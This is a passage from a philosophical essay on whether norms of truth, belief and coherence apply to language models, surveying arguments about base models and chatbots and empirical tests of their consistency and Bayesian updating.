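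The arguments against assertion extend more easily to base models. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a sentence has no meaning without a speaker's intention, this applies to base models at least as much as to chatbots. Almotahari's test gives the same result for both, since nobody owes a base model an apology for stopping it mid-sentence. Make-believe also covers base models, because almost anything can be a prop. Mallory borrows an example of cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story about three bears, which people could still read and enjoy.

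A base model's text can become part of an assertion if someone adopts it. Suppose a pharmacy gives a base model the words "Our shop closes at" and automatically posts the model's continuation on its website. The model has only continued a text, but the pharmacy has told its customers when it closes. If the time is wrong, the pharmacy has broken the truth norm.

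## What all language models share and where they differ

If a pharmacy posts a base model's guess about its closing time, the norm of truth applies to the pharmacy. If developers trained a chatbot to give correct answers, the norm may apply to the chatbot itself. A norm for language models as such would have to come from something that these two models share with every other language model. It wouldn't be enough for each model to come under the norm for a reason of its own. (Every guest at a party may have promised someone to be home by midnight, but that doesn't make it a rule for guests.)

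### What belongs to the class

Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, point out that researchers, journalists and legislators all talk about "large language models" although the definition is unclear. They propose three criteria:

1. The system models text and can generate text to fit a given context.
2. Its developers trained it on a large amount of text, which for English means at least a billion tokens. (Rogers and Luccioni admit that any threshold is arbitrary.)
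3. People use what it learned for other tasks, for example by training it further or by writing suitable prompts.

The systems behind ChatGPT meet these criteria, and so does BERT, a network from 2018 that learned to fill in words hidden anywhere in a passage. A version of BERT with only 4.4 million weights also counts, because "large" refers to the training text, not the network. An n-gram model is a table of how often each word follows the few words before it. It involves no neural network, but it counts if it is built from enough text. Word2vec, which assigns each word a list of numbers, does not count because it can't generate text by itself.

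If "language model" refers only to neural networks, the term excludes n-gram models, so Rogers and Luccioni reasonably ask researchers to say which definition they use.

### Four things the models might have in common

Most systems that meet the three criteria today are transformers, but it is hard to see how a shared architecture could place them *under* a norm. Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of board-game moves, is also a transformer, and its design gives it no duty to be right about France, because the design determines how the network combines numbers but not what the numbers are for. An architecture can, however, limit what a network does. Millière and Buckner mention mathematical proofs that, under given constraints, transformers cannot solve certain problems. Such a proof might be a reason to excuse every transformer from a demand that none could meet.

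The training objective is a better candidate because it supplies a standard, which is to match how people write, whether or not what they write is true. For each token, a base model's error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that 70% of the web pages containing the words "A goldfish's memory lasts" continue with "three seconds", which is a myth, and 30% continue with "for months". If we treat each continuation as a single token, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 has an average error of 0.61. A model that gives the myth only 0.05 and the truth 0.95 has a higher average error, 2.11.

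This standard applies to every base model in the deflationary sense, since a base model's job is to match the text. But a chatbot that corrects the myth does its job well, even though it predicts the web pages badly. So the standard doesn't apply to post-trained models, and even for base models it concerns the probabilities of words, not beliefs about fish.

Training on human text might subject language models to a norm by giving their words meaning. Millière and Buckner report that Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's words inherit their reference from the training text. If so, the sentence "Goldfish forget everything after three seconds" is false even when a base model writes it. But the sentence would also be false in a phrase book, without the phrase book having broken any norm. Also, not all language models learn only from what people wrote. Rogers and Luccioni allow for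 synthetic text, such as sentences a program generates from templates, and they note that the training data usually includes computer code, music notation and records of chess games.

Makers and users also give models purposes, which can bring norms with them. But purposes vary more than anything else on the list. Developers trained SciBERT and Galactica mainly on scientific literature, while other people use language models to write love stories. The third criterion makes this variety part of the definition, because people can adapt a large language model to tasks other than its original one. A norm that comes from a purpose will therefore apply to the models that have that purpose, such as those post-trained for truthfulness.

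### The argument from pattern completion

Language models' shared features might instead show that norms of belief apply to none of them. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models complete patterns and cannot form, hold or revise beliefs.

Text generation can be described as a random walk. Every token is a point, and weighted arrows lead from each point to others. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and moves there. Settings such as temperature change how widely the walk wanders. On this description, a model's conclusion is only the point where the walk happened to end. No step in the procedure refers to truth, and the model draws true and false continuations from the same distribution.

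With two further premises, the argument bears on rationality:

1. Every language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a continuation according to learned probabilities.
2. A system that works this way distinguishes likely continuations from unlikely ones, but not true ones from false ones.
3. A system that can't distinguish true from false can't form, test or revise beliefs.
4. So no language model has beliefs.
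5. Norms of belief apply only to things that have beliefs.
6. So, as far as norms of belief are concerned, language models are arational.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue for the fourth step. They come close to arguing for the sixth when they write that contradictions do not undermine a model's epistemic integrity.

They also compare human judgement with a model's output at seven stages, and find a "fault line" at each:

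- **Grounding:** people start from what they perceive, and models start from text. Someone who hears "say that again and see what happens" notices the threat in the voice, but a model that reads a transcript may take the remark as neutral.
- **Parsing:** people take in a situation, whereas a model receives text cut into tokens.
- **Experience:** people draw on memories and on an intuitive grasp of objects and minds, and models draw on associations between words.
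- **Motivation:** emotions and goals guide people, while a model has no aims of its own.
- **Causality:** people reason about causes, and models rely on correlations.
- **Metacognition:** people notice that they are unsure and can withhold judgement, but a model has to produce something.
- **Value:** people have something to lose by being wrong.

According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, none of the usual improvements to language models overcomes their basic limitations. More data and larger networks make the probabilities more accurate but don't change the kind of computation. They argue that training on human ratings changes which answers are likely without giving the model goals, and that access to documents and tools makes a model more convincing but doesn't make it know more.

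#### Describing the procedure and explaining the result

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make only one of the two mistakes that Millière and Buckner find in the redescription fallacy. They treat a description of the procedure as if it were a complete account of what the system does. They avoid the other mistake, overlooking post-training, since they discuss it and deny that it matters.

The picture of a walk leaves out how the model arrives at the probabilities. An n-gram model looks them up in a table, which it can do only because it ignores all but the last few words. A transformer uses much more of the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible passages of 100 tokens, so no network could store a separate set of probabilities for each. Millière and Buckner make a similar point about Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that holds conversations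 by looking up every reply in a giant database. Language models can memorise only some passages word for word, and they also write text that appears nowhere in their training data, so they must somehow work out probabilities that they haven't stored.

Wu and colleagues trained a transformer to trace the values of letters in short programs. It was choosing likely continuations when it only guessed digits, and it was still doing so after it had learned to follow the assignments. If a program sets k = 2 and j = k and then asks for j, the likely continuation for the trained network is "2" because j is 2. Choosing the likely continuation and working out the right one can be the same process, so the second premise doesn't follow from the first.

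Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reasonably answer that everything the network needed was in the program, whereas the facts about goldfish are not in the user's prompt. The example shows that a system that completes text can follow a general procedure, but not that it has beliefs about the world. Whether a model has such beliefs depends on what its states are supposed to do, and so partly on its training.

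Millière and Buckner say that the training objective and the data plausibly constrain what a model can learn, but that nobody can reliably predict all of a model's abilities before training it. A network trained only to predict text may turn out to be able to translate or solve maths problems. Such an ability is less mysterious when researchers can trace it back to the data, as with a model that plays chess after reading thousands of games. Researchers have to study the trained model to find out which abilities it has.

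#### Arguments from causal history

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines a wider set of arguments against ascribing minds to chatbots. These arguments start from a model's causal history, which may mean how developers trained it or how it computes its output.

Some people argue that attributing mental states to language models is *superfluous*. If next-token prediction fully explains why a chatbot wrote that the museum is open, we don't need to suppose that it believes this. Others argue that a model's causal history *excludes* mental states. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text can't express an intention to communicate, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

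Grzankowski and colleagues say that an argument that mental explanations are superfluous succeeds only if the explanation in terms of training or computation meets two conditions. It must compete with the mental explanation, so that accepting it means giving up the mental one, and it must be the better explanation.

They doubt that explaining behavior by its mechanism usually competes with explaining it by beliefs and desires. A neuroscientist can explain in terms of nerve cells why a man reached for a glass, and it can still be true that he reached for it because he was thirsty. Someone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out beliefs in a chatbot has to say why nerve cells don't rule them out in a person. Arguments from the training objective face a similar problem, because "predict the next token" covers many different tasks. Predicting what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates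 is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem, and a network might learn to solve it by learning some logic.

On the second test, the explanation in terms of next-token prediction has the advantage of assuming less. But simplicity is a reason to prefer one explanation only if the two are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues find this one uninformative. It fits whatever a model writes, so it gives us no way to predict what the model will do. The hypothesis that a model can keep track of other people's beliefs predicts that it will succeed at a range of further tasks. A critic may object that the next-token explanation predicts failure when researchers change the details of a task. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. Both this hypothesis and the one about tracking beliefs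 are compatible with everything we know about next-token prediction.

A defender of the pattern-completion argument can make a better case by conceding that a model could multiply matrices and still have beliefs, then arguing that it reproduces what believers have written without evaluating any of it. This is a rival explanation to belief, and it predicts that the model should do worse where nobody has written anything similar. But the defender then needs evidence about each model, because the shared procedure can't establish this claim for all of them.

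Arguments for excluding language models have other difficulties. They require proof that a model lacks something, such as any representation of what its reader thinks. That is hard to show, and training on human ratings may favor models that represent what people think. The arguments also require agreement about what a mind needs, but cognitive scientists dispute, for example, whether consciousness requires embodiment.

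The same objection applies to the seven fault lines, because a difference between models and human beings matters here only if belief depends on it. A woman with severe amnesia may remember no particular event of her life and still contradict herself about whether Paris is in France. Someone with nothing at stake can also hold inconsistent beliefs. Grounding and metacognition are more closely connected to norms of belief, since they affect whether a model has evidence and can respond to it. But models also differ in these respects from one another and from the products that companies build on them.

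Grzankowski and colleagues think that arguments from causal history may still succeed against reports of conscious experience. People have written a great deal about how pain feels, so a model trained on their text would produce such reports whether or not it felt anything. Grzankowski and colleagues are more willing to ascribe beliefs to models because some accounts of belief require less. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, a belief is an internal state that has a content and plays the right causal role. They call such a state an "F-belief" and regard it as a real mental state, even if human belief involves more. They don't discuss whether coherence norms would govern F-beliefs. An F-belief can be false, which is some reason to think such norms could apply, but its falsehood is a fault only if the state was supposed to be true. Their argument is mainly about chatbots such as ChatGPT,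 Claude and Gemini, so it wouldn't show that every language model has F-beliefs.

### What is left of the rejection

The argument from pattern completion does not prove that all language models are exempt from norms of belief, but it is correct about some of them. An n-gram model looks up which words tend to come next, and nothing in it could be a belief about goldfish. The argument also correctly puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a norm of truth applies to a particular model. They have to point to something more than prediction, because prediction alone rewards the myth about goldfish when people repeat it.

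Quattrociocchi and colleagues are also right that fluent text is poor evidence that anything has weighed the facts. They use the term *Epistemia* for the condition in which a plausible-sounding answer makes a user feel that she knows something, although nobody has evaluated it. They say this can happen even when the answer is accurate. The warning applies whether or not models have beliefs, because a reader who accepts whatever a confident librarian tells her, without asking for a source, hasn't evaluated the answer either.

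Their recommendations fit this weaker version better than the original argument. They want researchers to test when a system expresses uncertainty, whether its conclusions rest on causes or only on correlations, and whether it declines to answer when it should. Researchers would have little reason to run these tests if the architecture already determined the results.

One of their claims already looks too strong for some models. They say that when a model writes "I'm not sure", the phrase is only a form of words with no signal of confidence behind it. But *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that the confidence stated by the best models does predict their other responses, and that the confidence stated by weak models does so significantly less well. The claim may therefore describe some language models fairly well and others badly.

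### The model, the chatbot and the conversation

A judgment about "a language model" can be about several different things. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, notes that in the strict sense a large language model is only a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system.

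A simple chatbot adds two loops to a language model. The inner loop samples one token after another until the reply is complete, and the outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. Engineers can then add image input, tools such as a web browser, and finally a robot body.

Shanahan thinks the word "belief" becomes more appropriate with each addition. He finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. People naturally speak loosely of what a chatbot thinks, but a simple chatbot can't go over to a pot, look inside and report whether it is full of water. He thinks the word originally belongs to situations where someone finds something out and changes what they say as a result. He stresses that his point is about when to use the word, not what beliefs really are. His ranking therefore doesn't prove that the bare network has no beliefs, but it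 does show that someone who says "language models have no beliefs" may be leaving a lot unsaid.

#### Which entity a user talks to

*Where is the Mind?*, a 2026 paper, sets out the candidates Chalmers considers for what we are talking to when we talk to a chatbot. One is the model, which is the same for millions of users. Another is the physical hardware, but a company may process successive messages of one conversation in New York, Texas and California. A third is the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, wherever the computers are.

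A company may also switch models mid-conversation, for example when a hard question calls for a model that writes out its reasoning. Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, a series of virtual instances that each take over the conversation from the last. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains his comparison with an online shopping cart, which the customer sees as one cart although computers around the world maintain it. *Where is the Mind?* defends the virtual instance instead and accepts that a conversation may involve more than one mind.

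The mechanics matter a great deal for coherence norms because they determine which information could have reached the thing that gave the answer. Congdon complains that this discussion concentrates on the mechanics and avoids the more interesting question of what we are interacting with.

A chatbot also plays a character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) compares a chat to a game of Dungeons & Dragons, in which two players sustain their characters by working out what the other has in mind. The paper argues on interpretationist grounds that such characters can have minds, and that a chatbot's character emerges from the exchange between user and model. But if a player's dwarf contradicts himself, we wouldn't usually call anyone irrational, because the player may have lost track of the story or may be playing a confused dwarf well.

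#### One pot, several verdicts

Suppose Ana and Ben share a kitchen and use the same chatbot in separate conversations. Ana tells it that she has just filled the big pot with water. Ben then empties the pot and mentions this in his own conversation. Later, both ask at the same time whether the pot is full, and the chatbot tells Ana that it is and Ben that it isn't. Ana then asks the chatbot to play a gloomy cook who thinks every pot in the house is empty, and in that role it complains that the big pot is empty.

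| What we judge | Information about the pot | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | None | No belief about this pot, so no contradiction |
| The post-trained assistant, across all conversations | Ana's message and Ben's, but never together | Gave two answers that can't both be true |
| Ana's conversation | Ana's message | Coherent and reasonable, but wrong |
| Ben's conversation | Ben's message | Coherent, reasonable and right |
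| The gloomy cook | The role that Ana described | Disagrees with the assistant, as the role requires |
| A product that shares notes between the two conversations | Both messages and their times | Should have told Ana that the pot was empty |

Even if we assume, as in the entries, that the things in question can have beliefs, the same few sentences can be contradictory, reasonable or careless, depending on which of them we judge. If the product also controlled a camera in the kitchen, we could criticise it for not looking.

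A conversation can also switch models partway through. Suppose Ana never mentions the gloomy cook, and the company's software moves her conversation to a different model at a quarter past six. She asks again whether the pot is full, and the new model says it is empty, although she has told it nothing new. On Chalmers's view, the thread has changed its answer for no reason, which looks like a breach of a diachronic norm. If each model's run is a separate entity, nobody has changed their mind, but the new entity has still failed to respond to its evidence, because it ignored Ana's message and was right only by luck.

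This freedom lets a critic make almost any chatbot look incoherent by treating all its conversations as one speaker, and lets a defender remove almost any contradiction by treating every reply as a new speaker. It seems better to choose the unit before looking at the answers, based on where the relevant information is stored. What Ana said about the pot exists only in her conversation, so the conversation is the unit to judge. Whatever the model has learned about the capital of Mongolia is in its weights, which every conversation uses. If the chatbot names different capitals to Ana and Ben, and neither has given it a reason to, the fault lies in something both conversations share.

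Someone who counts only threads as believers would say that in the Mongolia case two threads disagree, neither is incoherent, and the weights they share are a bad source. Two pupils may likewise disagree because they had the same muddled teacher. This position is consistent, but an engineer who wanted to correct the answers would still have to work on the model.

### Rules that makers lay down

Companies post-train their models towards general aims such as honesty, and they can also publish more detailed rules for how the models should behave. Suppose one company announces that its chatbot must never guess, while another announces that its copy of the same chatbot must always give its best guess. If both chatbots guess the year a bridge opened, the first breaks its company's rule and the second follows its company's rule, even though the two networks are identical.

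This makes sense if the rules only give people a measure. If a law requires a loaf to weigh 800 grams, an inspector can say that a 750-gram loaf is below standard. The baker has broken the law, but the loaf has no duty to be heavier. Similarly, a published rule lets customers check a chatbot against it and complain to the company.

When a woman joins a newspaper that forbids its reporters to guess, the rule applies to her from her first day, although nothing in her brain has changed. Her twin sister at another paper may be free to guess. But both sisters could already follow rules and find out what their employers demand. Announcing a rule doesn't create these abilities, and a printing press given the same rule still couldn't follow it.

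A company can train its chatbot to follow a rule, which can change what the model's internal states are supposed to do, or it can include the rule in the instructions that the chatbot receives with each conversation. In the first case, if the norm applies to the chatbot, it does so because of the training, and it would apply just as much if the company had kept the rule secret. In the second case, the wording of the rule matters. If the chatbot guesses less when the instructions forbid guessing, and applies the rule sensibly to cases that the instructions don't mention, it is at least responding to a norm, though this doesn't settle whether anyone can hold it to account. If the company publishes a rule on its website but never uses it in training or instructions, the rule is only a standard by which other people can judge the chatbot.

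A chatbot can break a rule against saying what it believes to be false only if it has beliefs. If it has none, it follows the rule however many falsehoods it writes, so its compliance would not show that it is honest. Honesty is also different from rationality. A liar can have coherent beliefs and good evidence for them, and a chatbot could sincerely report inconsistent opinions.

Companies can also set different rules, or change them at short notice, so such rules are unlikely to provide a norm for all language models. They may be more useful when they apply directly to people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues propose that people who use these systems in medicine, law or journalism disclose whether the system checked its sources and whether it could have declined to answer. A hospital can comply with that without deciding whether its chatbot has beliefs.

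## What tests of single models show about the class

Hofweber and colleagues treat which norms apply to language models as a matter for general argument, and whether each model complies as a matter for experiment. Similarly, a city council can decide whether its speed limit applies to electric scooters without timing any of them, but someone has to measure a particular scooter's speed to know whether it broke the limit.

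The division works well for a chatbot that occasionally contradicts itself, but less well in extreme cases. Interpretationists hold that a system has no beliefs if its behaviour fits no sensible set of them, so for them a bad enough score on a consistency test is evidence that norms of belief don't apply to the system at all. Betz and Richardson (2023) reason similarly in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*. They cite findings that the language models of the time could not produce consistent text or handle negation properly, and conclude that those models did not hold beliefs.

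The general argument also depends on facts about individual models. According to Hofweber and colleagues, coherence norms apply to a model if its developers post-trained it for truthfulness. Two companies may both say they did this, even if raters at one mostly rewarded politeness. So for each model, we have to check what its training rewarded before we ask whether it follows the norms.

Testers must also choose a norm before they can score a model. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tests how models reason about duties and permissions. In the standard logic of obligation, "You must post the letter" implies "You must post the letter or burn it", which sounds wrong to most people. A model that rejects this inference breaks a rule of the logic but follows ordinary usage. The study was designed to find out which pattern models follow, but a researcher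 who only wanted a score would have to choose one as correct.

### Small models trained on invented text

Outsiders can't control the text used to train a commercial chatbot, so Betz and Richardson trained their own models from scratch on a made-up language. It had names for 200 objects and two other words, which we can read as "before" and "after". Fifteen simulated authors each put objects in some order and wrote only sentences that they believed. They agreed on the order of between 5% and 75% of the objects and could disagree about the rest. The collection as a whole was therefore inconsistent, even though each text in it was consistent. Betz and Richardson made 60 such collections of 100,000 texts and trained one transformer on each. They measured a model's credence in "a before b" by hiding the middle word and taking the probability that the model gave to "before".

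The networks were not consistent. Betz and Richardson tested them for transitivity, which requires the credence in "a before c" to be at least the product of the credences in "a before b" and "b before c". Some networks broke this rule in more than 15% of cases. Their credences in contradictory sentences did add up to one, but the method nearly guarantees this because it takes the credences in "a before b" and "a after b" from the same set of probabilities.

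Betz and Richardson then trained each network on its own output. They had it write texts that started from sentences it was confident of, and trained it on these texts together with some of the original sentences. The procedure took 300 steps, and they repeated it four times for each network. Violations of transitivity and of several laws of probability became rarer or smaller. The procedure resembles a person working out the consequences of her firmest beliefs and adjusting her other beliefs to fit.

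Finally, Betz and Richardson gave each of the 240 resulting networks a sentence that contradicted something everyone who wrote its training texts had agreed on. Networks that continued to train on their own texts came to believe the new sentence, and their other credences moved roughly in the direction that Bayes' rule requires. Some conditional credences that should not change under the rule also changed, so Betz and Richardson call these networks noisy Bayesian agents at most. Networks that trained only on the new sentence also came to believe it, but became far more incoherent.

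In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) built a richer artificial world from people, places and other things in Wikidata, a public database. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about them. Some facts made others more likely. For example, someone who had studied at a school of architecture was more likely to be an architect. Sentences could also contain "and", "or", "not", "is true" and "is false". A transformer with 83 million weights memorised over 90% of the 100,000 facts.

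Hase and colleagues then edited the network's weights so that it would give a new answer about a single fact. They compared its probabilities with those that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach from the same text and the new fact. In one case, they changed where a woman called Grace Stone Coates had studied. In the invented world, this made it likely that she was a politician and not a Hollywood producer, but the network did not draw that conclusion. It did not even accept that the sentence giving her new place of study "is true". Across the 5,000 test cases, the network almost always gave the new answer to the edited question. When the edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, the network got that answer right only 1% of the time.

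The 1% figure is weaker evidence about rationality than it seems. Hofweber and colleagues require only that a model's beliefs fit together after an edit, and this network's beliefs didn't fit together even before it. Credences in *p* and not-*p* should add up to one. On a measure of how far the network broke this rule, where zero is perfect, it scored 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 after them. Hase and colleagues think that it never learned what words like "not" and "or" mean. If so, it is hard to say that it contradicted itself, since a person who doesn't know the French word "pas" doesn't contradict herself by agreeing to a French sentence and its negation.

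### Fitting the text and aiming at truth

A commercial chatbot may be inconsistent because it fails to be truthful or because it has successfully fit text that contradicts itself. Hase and colleagues add a third possibility for edited models, that the editing method was poor.

The two tasks conflict less often than this suggests. If 60% of the web pages about cracking knuckles said that it causes arthritis and 40% denied it, a network that matched these proportions would have credences of 0.60 and 0.40, which add up to one. More generally, if every author is consistent and takes a side on every question, the shares of authors who accept each sentence obey the axioms of probability, however much the authors disagree.

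Fitting the text can conflict with coherence when different people answer different questions. Perhaps worried parents mostly answer "Does it cause arthritis?", doctors mostly answer "Is it a myth that it causes arthritis?", and both groups say yes. A network that fits both kinds of conversation will say yes to both questions, even though the two answers contradict each other.

A tester who uses the transitivity rule can easily mistake disagreement for incoherence. Suppose that three authors put three objects in the orders *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. Two of the three place *a* before *b*, and two place *b* before *c*, so the rule requires a credence of at least 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, that *a* comes before *c*. But only one of the three places *a* before *c*. A network that matched the authors exactly would therefore break the rule, even though a sensible person who thought each author equally likely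 to be right would have the same credences. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that the rule is not a law of probability. They suspect that training on text amounts to holding a separate vote on each sentence. In this example, majorities would hold that *a* comes before *b*, *b* before *c*, and *c* before *a*.

Hofweber and colleagues propose separating the two tasks by controlling the text. Researchers would need four versions of a model, trained on either consistent or inconsistent text, with or without later training for truthfulness. If the later training made the model trained on inconsistent text more coherent, even on subjects that no rater had asked about, then the aim of truth would be having an effect of its own. If all four versions were equally incoherent, the cause would probably be something else, such as a failure to learn the word "not".

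The two experiments with invented text cover only part of this design, because they controlled the text but did not reward the networks for being truthful. The networks may therefore not be subject to coherence norms by the standard of Hofweber and colleagues.

Hofweber and colleagues also say that in this line of work a model's probabilities appear to track how incoherent its text is, and they take this largely as a sign that rational norms affect models. It seems to be better evidence that they don't, because a system that only predicts text would also become more incoherent as its text did. A norm of coherence would have a visible effect if the model stayed more coherent than its text. Still, the finding suggests that such models can be fairly coherent when their text is.

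### Larger base models and Bayes' rule

Larger base models trained on ordinary text are also more coherent. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested base models from five families, released between 2019 and 2024. In one example, they recorded the probabilities a model gave to William Shakespeare and to Jane Austen after the text "My favourite author is", then inserted "I prefer reading social observers" before that text and recorded them again. They also measured the probability the model gave to the words about social observers after text naming one author or the other.

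Bayes' rule connects these measurements. If the words about social observers are four times as likely after Austen as after Shakespeare, then reading them should multiply the odds of Austen over Shakespeare by four. Imran and colleagues made 6,460 comparisons of this kind, on ten subjects. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed changes, both on a logarithmic scale. It is 1 if the observed changes rise in a straight line with the expected ones, and 0 if the two are unrelated. The table compares a small and a large model from each family. In the last column, 1 would mean that the model changed its odds by the right amount on average.

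| Family | Weights (billions) | Coefficient | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 / 1.61 | 0.48 / 0.60 | 0.35 / 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 / 12.00 | 0.51 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 / 10.31 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 / 8.03 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 / 14.77 | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.48 |

The coefficient rose with model size in every family, except for one pair of GPT-2 models. It also rose with scores on four of six common tests of ability, but Imran and colleagues found no significant link between the coefficient and how long a model had been trained.

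Every model changed its odds too little. For the largest Qwen model, evidence that should multiply the odds by four would typically multiply them by about two. The coefficient does not penalise this, because a model that always changed its log odds by exactly half the right amount would still score 1. Measuring the average error has a different fault, because a network that gives every word the same probability has an error of zero. It never changes its odds, and its own probabilities imply no change. Imran and colleagues suspect that Fluri and colleagues found GPT-4 no more Bayesian than GPT-3.5 in 2023 because they used an error measure.

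The trend is puzzling if, as Hofweber and colleagues argue, base models are under no norm of coherence. Good prediction may be enough to explain it. Suppose that 40 people write that Austen is their favourite author and 20 name Shakespeare. Twenty of Austen's readers and two of Shakespeare's say that they like social observers. The odds of Austen over Shakespeare start at 2:1. The remark is five times as common among Austen's readers, and among the people who make it the odds are 20:2, or 10:1, just as Bayes' rule requires. The rule holds for any such set of counts because it is arithmetic about proportions. A model that matched the proportions in its text would come close to obeying the rule without aiming to, and larger models match text better. (The fit need not be perfect, since people who mention social observers first may differ from people who name an author first.)

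A base model can conform to a norm that doesn't apply to it, just as a photocopy of a consistent document is consistent even though the copier has no duty to avoid contradictions. The trend is some evidence against the further remark by Hofweber and colleagues that we should not generally expect a base model's credences to obey the laws of probability, but it does not affect their claim about which norms apply.

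Someone who thinks that base models have beliefs about writers can read the same figures as improving compliance with a norm. To decide between the two readings, researchers could look for cases where good prediction requires bad reasoning. For example, people often ignore how rare a disease is when they judge what a positive test means. If a base model only predicts, a larger one should reproduce this mistake more faithfully when it continues text by someone who makes it. A larger model that corrected the mistake in a text whose author plainly would not have would be harder to explain as prediction alone.

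### Tests of chatbots

Results for base models can't be assumed to hold for chatbots, because post-training changes the probabilities that a model assigns. *AGM-Bench* (2026) tested seven models with 2,400 artificial scenarios based on AGM theory, a set of rules for revising beliefs. Suppose a user says that Priya lives in Leeds and owns a dog, then later says that she has never lived in Leeds and lives in York. A rational reader accepts the new information, stops believing that Priya lives in Leeds, and still believes that she owns a dog.

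The models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they systematically changed more than they needed to. When a scenario involved successive revisions, they kept withdrawn information and gave up beliefs that the new information did not affect. Two of the seven, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are models from January 2025 trained to reason in writing. *AGM-Bench* found that models of this kind handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models, but got worse faster as revisions accumulated.

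Accepting new information is not always rational. Hase and colleagues point out that a chatbot can sometimes keep its beliefs true and coherent only by doubting what a user says. AGM theory requires a reasoner to accept new information, so a model could do well on this rule because it reasons well or because it agrees with whatever people tell it. Failures to keep unrelated beliefs are easier to interpret, since no view about a user's reliability would justify dropping those beliefs.

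#### Asking the same question again

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question several times in a row and tracked the probabilities they gave each option. A Bayesian condition called the martingale property requires a current credence to equal the average of the credences expected later. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.60, which rises to 0.80 after it answers B. To satisfy the property, the probability must fall to 0.30 after any other answer, because 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.60. If it falls only to 0.50, the average is 0.68, so the model's confidence in B will predictably rise, on average, without its learning anything about the question.

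The models drifted in this way at first, but their probabilities settled after enough answers. Further training with a penalty for inconsistency reduced the drift without making the answers less accurate. *From Drift to Coherence* treats the settled probabilities as coherent beliefs. But a model that copied its first answer forever would also satisfy the condition, since its credence in B would go to 1 with probability 0.60 and to 0 otherwise. The test can reveal a fault in how a model's credences change, but passing it doesn't show that the model has thought about the question.

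#### Comparing what models report with what they do

Another 2026 study, *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, compares the probabilities that models report for a diagnosis with the decisions they make. It derives conditions under which no rational agent could both hold the reported probabilities as beliefs and decide as the model did. For example, suppose a model treats a patient whose chance of infection it puts at 20%, but refuses the same treatment to a similar patient whose chance it puts at 40%. No view about the harms and benefits of treatment would make both decisions rational, so either the figures are not the model's beliefs or the model is irrational. The test can't show which, and someone who doubts that the model has beliefs will prefer the first explanation.

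*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures models' beliefs during games by asking the player for probabilities and by reading them from its internal activity with a trained probe. It applies the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to both sets of probabilities. The expected changes in belief depend on how likely the opponent, also a language model, was to make each move. A player that misjudged its opponent could therefore score badly even if it drew the right conclusions from what it believed about that opponent. Imran and colleagues avoid this problem by taking all the probabilities from the model under test.

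### From failure to incapacity

It is tempting to conclude from a poor score that a model can't reason. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests from other teachers. The tutor begins to suspect that she has memorised his questions. They call the corresponding argument about language models the robustness strategy:

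1. If a model has a certain ability, it should do well on every task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept arguments of this form in principle, but add that a failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. They use the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A tired pianist can play badly without having lost her skill. Millière and Rathkopf applied the distinction to language models in 2024, arguing that a model may fall short of its competence because a task makes extra demands, the model runs out of computation, or one internal mechanism interferes with another.

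The networks that Betz and Richardson trained did not give a credence close to 1 to a sentence that had just appeared in the text, although this looks like the easiest task of all. The training texts hardly ever repeated a sentence, so the failure may reflect those texts more than any general inability to draw conclusions.

The wording of a question can also produce failures. Ozeki and colleagues found that even the best models they tested were often inconsistent about basic inferences, such as from being obliged to do something to being permitted to do it. In one item, the premise is "You must take care of your health" and the conclusion is "You can choose to take care of your health". A reader might well reject this inference, since "can choose to" suggests that you may also choose not to. The wording would not explain every error they found, but the example shows why a tester should use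 several wordings before deciding that a model doesn't understand obligation.

Excuses like these need evidence, which a tester can get by removing the supposed obstacle. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on 15 kinds of task that involve writing, checking or repairing formal proofs. A program checked the proofs. It ignored small slips in notation and found the first real mistake, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou could tell a bad plan from a good plan badly carried out. Leading models often planned surprisingly well but carried out their plans unreliably.

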